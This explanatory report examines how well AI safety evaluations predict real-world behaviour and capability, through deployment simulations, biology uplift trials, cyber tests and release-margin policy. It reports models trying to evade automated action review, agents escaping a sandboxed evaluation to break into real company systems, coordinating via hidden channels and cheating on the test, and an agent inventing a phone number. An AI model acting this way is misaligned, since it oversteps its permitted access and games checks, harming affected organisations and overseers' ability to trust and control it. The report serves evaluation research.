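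OpenAI has nevertheless used the method to assess agents before release. In its simulation, it found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories. Nearly all of this misalignment was of low severity, and the rate of level-3 misbehaviour was 0.01% for both models.

A later simulation covered more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for high-severity misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to get around Codex's automatic review of its actions, while Sol tried in 5% of cases. Both results compare one simulation with another, so they are better evidence of which model is safer than of how often either misbehaves in real use.

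### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Outside researchers can't repeat the main study, because the conversations are private. OpenAI tested a public substitute, WildChat, which is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users shared their conversations in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Three GPT-5 models each wrote new replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, a little better than chance.

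*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) added two older OpenAI models. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. With WildChat data, calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1 at roughly the rate seen in real use, even though the models in the original conversations had never shown it.

The predictions were much less accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all kinds of misalignment, unless a few extreme errors account for most of the first figure. It is still plausible that the predictions were worse for agents' work, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations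 had no more than two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the grader didn't see it, the average error for misalignment rose from 3.6 times to 4.0 times. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a guess as fact. Developers may eventually lose this evidence too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

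Because anyone can use WildChat, it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 of its prompts, then had GPT-5.4 check each reply for anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because WildChat reveals a tendency that also matters when the stakes are high, or because Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking.

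### Forecasts for later releases

The nearest thing to a replication is OpenAI's own use of the method on later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations with GPT-5.5 and compares it with a simulation of GPT-5.5, which cancels any error that affects both equally. OpenAI expected about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Only two predicted changes were statistically significant: disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories. With ten independent categories and no real changes, such a test would give about one false alarm on average.

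The simulation itself seems to have improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories where chance could explain them. This test measures only how faithful the simulated environment is, so it can't show how much users' conversations will change after GPT-5.6 Sol's release.

OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. In April, for example, it predicted about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models with the new method. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI simulates or counts harassment. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old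 simulation and graders and rerunning them on the real conversations after release.

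## How do test scores compare with results from people, laboratories and live networks?

OpenAI could check its forecasts because the misbehaviour it predicted occurs in ordinary conversations. Researchers do not want to wait for a real attack to check a test of dangerous capability, so they watch people attempt a safe version of the harmful task or give a model a real task outside the laboratory. In 2026, models also broke into real companies' computers during tests, which provided unplanned evidence.

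### What novices gain on paper

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with a model than without. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on eight sets of biology problems that people solve at a computer. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked either with the internet alone or with the internet and several leading models, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

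Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, p/(1 − p).

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, while expert virologists without models scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these scores don't establish that the novices had become better than them. The latest models score 55 to 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

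Models alone also outscored novices using models on a molecular biology test in the study, 49% to 25%. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. For users like these, a model's own score overstates how well they will do with it. This is deployment shift, because the score is a fair measure of the model working alone and the error comes from adding users. The pattern reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, but a few participants had found questions from that exam posted online.

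On one long virology task, the models gave no measurable uplift. Participants scored 53% with them and 58% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so the internet-only group didn't have to find it. The organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result hard to rely on. It still illustrates that uplift depends on what the comparison group already has.

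### What novices gain at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that stand in for reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carries a fluorescent marker gene.

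The 153 participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but were trained only in safety and in using language models, and they had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used a model.

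Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks, and four in the model group did. Both this trial and the written study used o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 models, so a difference in model generation can't explain why the results look so unlike each other:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
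| Growing cells (laboratory) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| All three core tasks (laboratory) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites another written result, in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. This is an odds ratio, so it can't be compared directly with the ratios in the table. As an odds ratio, the cell-growing result would be 1.8 instead of 1.25.

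With only four successes against five, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have either cut success by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the study would have missed a doubling of the odds, from roughly 7% of people succeeding to 12%, about two times out of three.

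The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, including a pipetting exercise and a final measurement task. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The upper limit happens to match that of the raw comparison. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance.

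The trial did find signs that the models helped. Participants with models finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The results make a very large uplift from those models unlikely for novices like these, but a modest one is still quite plausible, so "no uplift" is too strong a summary.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

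Some people took the result as proof that tacit knowledge, which comes only from doing the work, is important. In support of this view, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. But if the problem was that the models gave wrong advice, a better model would remove much of it.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the reason in the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They studied the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a method of joining them before doing anything by hand. The trial's records showed that 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 of them produced the right result, which seemed to point to poor bench skills.

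However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That leaves 29 people whose plans could have worked. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%, about twice what the original records implied.

The trial's coding of this step passed 23 of the 27 people who went on to use the wrong pieces, much like a grader with a very high false-alarm rate. This calibration error distorted the explanation of the result but not the result itself, because completion of each task was measured in the laboratory.

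If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who got the plan right may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis of this step also covers only the group with models. Hong and colleagues report that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but if that comparison uses the same coding, it can't show whether the models' advice was worse than what people found online.

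Written tests clearly overstated how much these novices would gain at the bench, but these data are not enough to separate calibration error from deployment shift. Part of the shift is a change of user. Experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or may fail to spot a wrong answer. But the models also made mistakes in analysing DNA sequences, which a written test that covered such work better could have caught. Separating the two sources of error would take a trial in which some novices got expert help with their questions and did the same bench work as the rest.

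Heavier use of the models, measured in tokens per session, did not predict success at growing cells either, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues think their participants may have needed more prompting practice than a four-hour course could provide.

### Does the result apply to newer models?

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. In their reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues support this warning by reporting that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. This evidence is about the models' advice and doesn't establish that novices with a 2026 model would finish the work. As of November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a trial to test this as something for the future.

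Written tests have also become less useful for judging the newest models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risk.

A discount computed from the 2025 studies, say 1.42 at the bench for every 3.4 on paper, may not hold for newer models. Part of it came from wrong advice that the tested models gave. If newer models have stopped giving wrong advice, the discount is too large for them, and a developer who applied it to their written scores would underestimate the risk.

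Expert judgement isn't an obvious substitute. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and people with a record of accurate forecasting came closest, at 8% and 16%. After learning the result, but before anyone had published the reanalysis, the forecasters expected 7% of the model group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models.

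Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a larger effect would change the risk of an outbreak. If 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would thus roughly double the estimated risk. The trial gave everyone a finished laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so its success rates probably overstate how many novices could do the whole job alone. This difference is an example of deployment shift, and its size has been estimated only by human judgement.

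### Simulated networks and real break-ins

AISI's 32-step corporate network, "The Last Ones", stands in for a real company's network, as the safe virus stands in for a dangerous one in biology. It has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which pushes results above what a model would achieve against a well-defended company, while a token limit can push them below it. These differences all count as deployment shift if the test is meant to predict a real attack on such a company. Nobody can say whether the upward or downward error is larger without a success rate from real, defended networks.

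A test with live internet access wouldn't settle this by itself, because its success rate would measure something different. In the simulation, every attempt starts inside the same network with an instruction to attack. On the open internet, an agent can choose among targets, look for help, and face defences that change from day to day. The testers also have to stop it before it does damage, so they may count a break-in as a success even though it would be only the first step for an attacker. If an agent gained access in 20% of live attempts and completed 60% of simulated ones, the difference could come from the defences, the choice of targets or the definition of success.

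OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026, models in an internal cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into live systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges, moved between machines and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

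This was not the only case. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence about capability. AISI could not tell from its simulation whether Mythos Preview would get past real defences. OpenAI's models did get past those of at least one real company, so we can no longer claim that such models succeed only against simulated targets. However, the incident involved different models from the one AISI tested, and hundreds of agents working together, so it doesn't prove that AISI's simulation understated capability.

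The test also gives no usable success rate. The agents were reading each other's messages, so 700 out of 1,200 does not imply a 58% propensity to attack. If their behaviour had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 agents would count for about as much as two independent ones under the formula for clustered results. People also heard about this test because it went wrong, and nobody has published a count of similar tests in which the agents stayed where they were.

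Reports on evaluations usually state "no internet access" as a fact about the test. After these incidents, testers should treat it as an assumption and verify it while the test is running. If agents fetch the answers from outside, their score overstates their skill at the assigned problems, which is a calibration error. The same score understates what the agents can do to a real network, because it leaves out the break-in. Runs that share a hidden message board also aren't independent, so any error margin that treats them as separate is too narrow.

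Fixing a particular leak may not be enough. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI's models used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat weeks before the attack. OpenAI patched the vulnerabilities and resumed training, but the models rebuilt their communication channel within days.

Defenders also use AI. Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. A simulated network will therefore represent real targets less and less well unless testers update its defences as well as the attackers.

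### When people judge the same software

Automated grading is most convenient in software, because one program can run tests on another. But the tests check only what somebody specified. For instance, METR's staff saw no use in the AI evaluations that models had designed, but those evaluations could have passed an automatic check that each one ran and returned a score.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that is graded in two ways. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long professional tasks, for expert reviewers to grade by hand, but results are commonly reported from a variant graded by a language model. The paper also mentions audits of whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's solutions to SWE-Bench, a well-known set of coding problems.

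Suppose that 40% of a model's solutions pass the automated tests and maintainers would accept half of those. If the target is work that a maintainer would accept, the tests overstate it by 20 points, which is a calibration error. But some of the rejected solutions may work and have been turned down for their style, which matters if the target is working code. To check how much of the gap comes from strict reviewing, reviewers could judge model and human solutions together, without knowing which are which. If they also rejected a third of the human solutions that passed the tests, strict reviewing would explain a good part of the gap.

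How much of this applies depends on the danger being evaluated. An attacker doesn't need tidy, maintainable code, so a maintainer's rejection is a poor reason to lower an estimate of hacking ability. Human judgement is much more relevant to the danger that models could take over AI research, because results speed up research only if researchers can use them.

### What a randomised trial adds, and what it costs

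The most valuable part of the biology trial may be the group without models, which provides a comparison that testing a model by itself can't. Nearly 69% of novices with models learned to grow human cells. That figure would look alarming on its own, but 55% of novices with only the internet also learned to do it.

But precise results require large trials. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual 5% significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number to about 540 in each group.

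The trial's most favourable result would not pass the stricter threshold. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of the others (p = 0.025). Counting only the people who stayed also weakens the protection that random assignment gives against bias, because having a model may affect who drops out.

Researchers also lose some control over what they test in trials with people. The guidelines list several threats of this kind, two of which arose in the laboratory trial. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI for study. Even if they had received the full benefit of the models, this would have shrunk the measured difference by only about 5%, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The available models also changed, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the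 trial and participants got access to both. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, which makes the cause of any effect clearer but makes the test less like real use, because a real user would switch to the better model.

METR (2026) published reflections by one of the people who ran the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Staff and time mattered more than money. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. A benchmark can produce a first result for a new model within days.

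The trial also covered only one kind of user. Testing whether models help teams of experts design something new would be much harder, since experts are difficult to recruit and novel research has no agreed measure of success. According to METR's author, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects. Participants may not have had time to learn to use the models well, and outside developers may later build tools that make the same models more useful.

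### One real task at a time

An open-world evaluation gives an agent a long, messy task in the real world, and people then closely study what it did. Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations on five dimensions: how open the setting is, how long and complex the task is, how many tasks there are, whether people may step in, and whether the result rests on reading logs or on a single score. Few evaluations fit the open-world description on all five.

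In their first experiment, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the program, sign it, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and see the app through review. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention from a person after it forgot where it had stored some credentials.

Ordinary benchmarks can understate a model's ability when an agent fails because of an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Letting a person remove the obstacle corrects for this. But the more a person helps, the harder it is to tell what the agent did by itself, and an attacker who wants to run a thousand agents can't help each one.

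A success in such an experiment shows only the minimum that agents can do, as in AISI's simulated network, although Kapoor and colleagues describe these experiments as a way to find the upper bound. One success in one attempt also gives very little information about reliability, because the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

The logs contain details that a pass or fail result would leave out. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's review process, which is a small piece of evidence about propensity from a test of capability. The experiment cost about $1,000, but 97.5% of that went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Developing the app took about $25 worth of tokens. Using the full $1,000 to judge whether spammers could afford to flood the store with apps would therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

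These experiments are poor at ranking models because, with only one or two runs per agent, chance can affect the results more than the difference between two agents does. Larger samples soon become unaffordable. One experiment, in which Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, cost about $20,000. Experts also need a long time to read the logs, which may run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and they can still miss things.

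The world also changes between runs. Later agents may find an earlier solution online, which would make them look more capable than they are. Other changes can make agents look less capable. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, and advise app stores to prepare for automated spam. If Apple tightens its checks, a newer agent could fail the same task without being any less capable than the first.

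## How should a release decision allow for these errors?

Testers can reduce the error due to chance by using more tasks and runs, and they can correct for a calibration error if they have measured it. They usually can't correct for deployment shift in advance, but a developer can leave a safety margin between the test result and the level it judges unacceptable, restrict the release so that real use stays close to the test, or test again when conditions change.

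### A reading of 12% and a limit of 30%

In a hypothetical case, a grader passes 12% of a model's test runs on a harmful task. The developer will release the model only if the users it worries about would succeed with it at most 30% of the time. Experts find that the grader passes eight of every nine successes and no failures, so the corrected success rate is 12% ÷ (8/9) = 13.5%.

Three errors remain whose size the developer can only limit. Suppose each has a 5% chance of exceeding its allowance:

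| Error | Allowance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | × 1.33 | Chance, with about 180 independent runs |
| Elicitation | × 1.3 | What more skilful testers would have got from the same set-up |
| Deployment shift | × 1.5 | Users with better tools and bigger budgets than the testers had |

Multiplying everything gives 13.5% × 1.33 × 1.3 × 1.5 = 35%, which is over the limit. The other method treats the errors as independent. Errors that multiply have logarithms that add, and for independent errors the squares of the spreads add:

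combined factor = exp √((ln 1.33)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.5)²) = exp(0.56) = 1.75

This gives 13.5% × 1.75, or about 24%, which is under the limit. This method therefore permits the release while the other blocks it, even though both use the same test and allowances.

Multiplying makes sense when the developer doesn't know how the errors are related. Whatever the relationship, the chance that at least one error exceeds its allowance is at most 15%, so the probability that the true rate is no higher than 35% is at least 85%. If the errors are independent, multiplying is very cautious. If they are also log-normal and centred on zero, the true rate would exceed 35% only about 0.3% of the time.

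The second method requires the errors to be independent and as likely to make the measured rate too high as too low. Elicitation error fails the second condition, because testers can fall short of a model's best performance but can't exceed it. Deployment shift can make the true rate higher or lower than the measured rate. For example, it may be lower if real targets have defenders that the test lacked.

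### Errors with a common cause

Errors from elicitation and deployment shift can also share a cause. If good prompts and software improve a model unusually much, the testers probably missed more of its ability than they allowed for, and users with better tools will probably add more ability than the developer expected. The two errors would then tend to be large together, whereas treating them as independent assumes that one will often be small when the other is large. The developer should multiply errors that share a cause, then combine the product with the independent errors.

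| Assumption | Upper estimate of the rate in use |
|---|---|
| All three independent, each as likely to raise the rate as to lower it | 24% |
| Elicitation and shift independent, but both only raise the rate | 27% |
| Elicitation and shift share a cause | 28% |
| Elicitation and shift share a cause, and both only raise the rate | 29% |
| All three allowances multiplied | 35% |

The size of the allowances matters at least as much as the method. A developer might take the 1.5 for shift from OpenAI's deployment simulation, but that was the median error, so half of the forecasts missed by a larger factor. If the errors are log-normal, a factor with only a 5% chance of being too small would be about 2.7, and even the more lenient method would then give 39%. OpenAI's forecasts were about misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, so the errors for a dangerous capability could be larger or smaller.

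The method also affects which remedy is worth using. About 1,100 independent runs instead of 180 would lower the multiplied figure to just under 30%. Under the independence assumption, even unlimited runs would lower the estimate only from 24% to 22%, because shift accounts for most of the total. Restricting the release to users whose tools match those in the test might cut the allowance for shift to 1.1, which would lower the multiplied figure to 26% without more testing.

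An allowance for shift also runs out as methods improve. If better methods raise users' success by 5% a month in relative terms, an allowance of a factor of 1.5 covers about eight months. A developer that hosts its model can retest before then and withdraw the model if necessary. One that has published the weights can't withdraw them, so its margin has to cover every improvement that anyone makes later.

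### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers most of these errors in detail. It is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission starts enforcement, which includes requesting access to models.

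The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the Code to define measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and to apply them with a safety margin. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must take account of three sources of uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in capability after the assessment
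- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or the "historical accuracy of similar assessments"
- safeguards that users might get around or switch off

The passage on margins gives no number or formula. The phrase about historical accuracy comes closest to basing the margin on measured error, but companies can decide how past errors translate into a margin. They may also express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and it isn't clear how anyone would subtract a margin from those. They must, however, give details of the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold.

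The Code is more specific about elicitation. Testers must at least match the skill of the people expected to misuse the model, and the tools and software expected to be used with it. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them or deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and calls for enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the score. In the invented case, these provisions should reduce the allowances for elicitation and shift, though the Code doesn't specify by how much.

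Companies must update their report if something seriously undermines the case for release. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a larger computing budget, new uses, serious incidents, and findings that weaken the external validity of the original tests. For their most capable models, companies must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. When the company itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. But if outsiders discover a better way to use the model, the company can't start a new assessment until it learns of the discovery, so the margin has to cover the time until then.

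### Company frameworks

Companies also set their own rules. As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic (2026) announced a substantially revised version 3.0 in February, saying it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has sections on regular risk reports and on external review, including the choice of reviewers and their access.

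Ziosi and colleagues report that companies mostly rely on capability thresholds and often omit the safety margins that regulatory documents call for. Some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others apply particular safeguards. This criticism dates from April 2026 and covers companies in general, so it doesn't establish what Anthropic's July version requires or which of the three companies leaves out a margin.

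METR (2025) compares the Code's wording with that of METR's example framework for developers, which also calls for "appropriate safety margins". To base a margin on measured error, a company would have to keep its past forecasts, compare them with later results, and state how often its chosen margin would have been wide enough. The Code permits this calculation but doesn't require it.

### How late would a weak test raise the alarm?

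The allowances so far apply to one model at one time. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens as successive AI systems become more dangerous and evaluators watch for one to cross a threshold.

They put all danger on a single scale and describe a set of tests by its sensitivity r(y), the rate at which the tests detect danger at level y. Evaluators take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate. If the true level has risen past the threshold y* to y, the probability that they have noticed is

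P(detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this probability becomes 1 − exp(−k(y − y*)). For a system half a unit past the threshold, it is 63% if k is 2 and 22% if k is 0.5.

In one illustration, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per step of AI progress. The more sensitive tests detect the crossing 0.5 steps late on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive detect it 1.5 steps late and have just under a 10% chance of missing it altogether.

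Bova and colleagues then let the sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of resources for harder tests. The weaker set now misses the crossing 40% of the time. Its average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because the average includes only detected crossings, and many late detections have become misses. Evaluators who looked only at average delay would wrongly conclude that their tests had improved.

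The same formula gives the margin required for a set of tests. If evaluators raise the alarm at a level m units below the real limit, the probability that a system reaches the limit unnoticed is exp(−km). Keeping that probability to 5% requires a margin of about 3/k, which is 1.5 units for the sensitive tests and 6 units for the weaker ones. There are only five units below the threshold, so no margin would be wide enough to meet the 5% target with the weaker tests.

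This is theory, and Bova and colleagues chose the numbers purely for illustration. They found it hard to infer sensitivities from real evaluations and expect some of their assumptions to fail in practice. The formula also treats detection at different levels as independent, but a model might hold back on every test. If the chance of that is 10%, the chance of missing the crossing can't fall below 10%, however many tests evaluators add.

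One simulation by Bova and colleagues gives reason for caution about basing margins on "historical accuracy". In it, spending on new tests starts high but falls quickly because developers are competing. The estimates track danger well at first, then fall far behind once systems pass the level the early tests cover. A company that set its margin from the early record would make it too narrow for the larger errors that came later. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a testing budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers, so that evaluators can see the threshold approaching and still detect a crossing.

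### False alarms and missed dangers

A wider margin lowers the chance of releasing a dangerous model and raises the chance of holding back an acceptable one. If the developer can put both costs on one scale, it should hold the model back when

P(rate in use exceeds the limit) > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

In the invented case, the probability that the true rate exceeds 30% is about 1% if all three errors are independent and about 3.5% if the elicitation and shift errors share a cause. A developer who thinks a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should hold the model back if that probability is above about 2%, so it would release the model under the first assumption but wait under the second. If it thinks a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad, it should wait under both.

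One argument for wide margins is that a catastrophe may be irreversible, while a delay usually isn't. Another is that elicitation error and deployment shift probably leave the true rate above the measured rate more often than below it. The Code also cites the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the scientific data.

But multiplying all the allowances would cause false alarms. The developer would hold back every model with a corrected reading above 11.6%, including many whose rate in use would have stayed below 30%. Those models might have helped people who defend networks or develop medicines. One of the Code's principles favours targeted measures for this reason, such as reducing biological risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical capabilities.

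False alarms can also weaken later warnings. Bova and colleagues describe how people under deadline pressure may dismiss an early sign of danger as a false positive and then design new tests to justify the dismissal. But they assume in their model that tests never overstate danger, so it can't be used to determine how wide a margin can be before it becomes counterproductive.

A developer can reduce the conflict by using two margins. A result within the wider margin would trigger a second, more thorough test, and only a result within the narrower margin would block the release. A false alarm at the first stage would then add perhaps a few weeks of testing. The second test needs different tasks, graders or elicitation methods, because a repeat of the first would have the same errors.

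### Can testing show that a capability is absent?

Some researchers object that no margin can correct a test on which the model never succeeds, because multiplying zero by 2.6 still gives zero. The 3/n rule allows for chance, since 100 runs without a success are compatible with a success rate of about 3%. The allowances for elicitation and shift raise that to about 6%. But this adjustment works only if better elicitation multiplies the success rate by a modest factor. It fails if a missing tool or a low token limit kept a capable model at zero.

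The estimate in Bova and colleagues' model is also only a lower bound on danger, and they leave estimating what AI systems *cannot* do for future work. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, have a related limit. Ziosi and colleagues argue that a safety case can't rule out risks nobody has identified, and may create a false sense of security about unpredictable failures with severe consequences.

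The objection is correct if "absent" means that nobody could ever get the capability out of the model. But a release decision can rest on a narrower claim, that specified users won't reach a specified success rate before the next test. Redwood Research's red-team comparison can support such a claim about lone amateurs over a few months, but it can hardly support one about a state intelligence service or about a model whose weights anyone can download. In those cases, the developer would do better to assume that the capability is present and ask whether the safeguards would hold.

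The Code also allows companies to compare a new model with one already judged safe enough. They can skip some outside testing if they foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, its scores are no higher within a "negligible" margin of error, and no other known difference would materially raise the risk. They must also leave a wide enough margin for measurement error. This comparison needs many runs. If each model succeeds in about 12% of 180 independent runs, the 95% interval for the difference is about 7 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 8,100 runs per model, although running both models on the same tasks could reduce that number. The comparison would still miss any elicitation problem that affects only the new model.

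### Who can check a forecast after release?

To base a margin on past accuracy, someone has to find out what happened after earlier releases. The developer has most of the data on ordinary misbehaviour, because it stores the conversations and can run its graders on them. It knows less about how its models behave in other companies' products. For misuse, the decisive evidence is often outside the developer's records. A chat log may show that someone asked for help with an attack, but only the victim or an investigator may know whether the attack succeeded.

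Ziosi and colleagues divide the data that could fill these gaps into three groups: where organisations use the models, how people use the applications built on them, and what harm results. Companies release little data about where models are used and inconsistently collect data about how people use the applications. Outside legal reporting duties, much of their reporting on harm is voluntary. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved. Such reports can show that a forecast was much too low, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts.

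The Code also gives outside evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and its written reasoning where available. A company that considers its model similarly safe to an earlier one is exempt. Evaluators may publish what they find, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This access lets evaluators repeat a capability test with better elicitation. It doesn't include records of real use, so they can't check a forecast of how often the model misbehaves.

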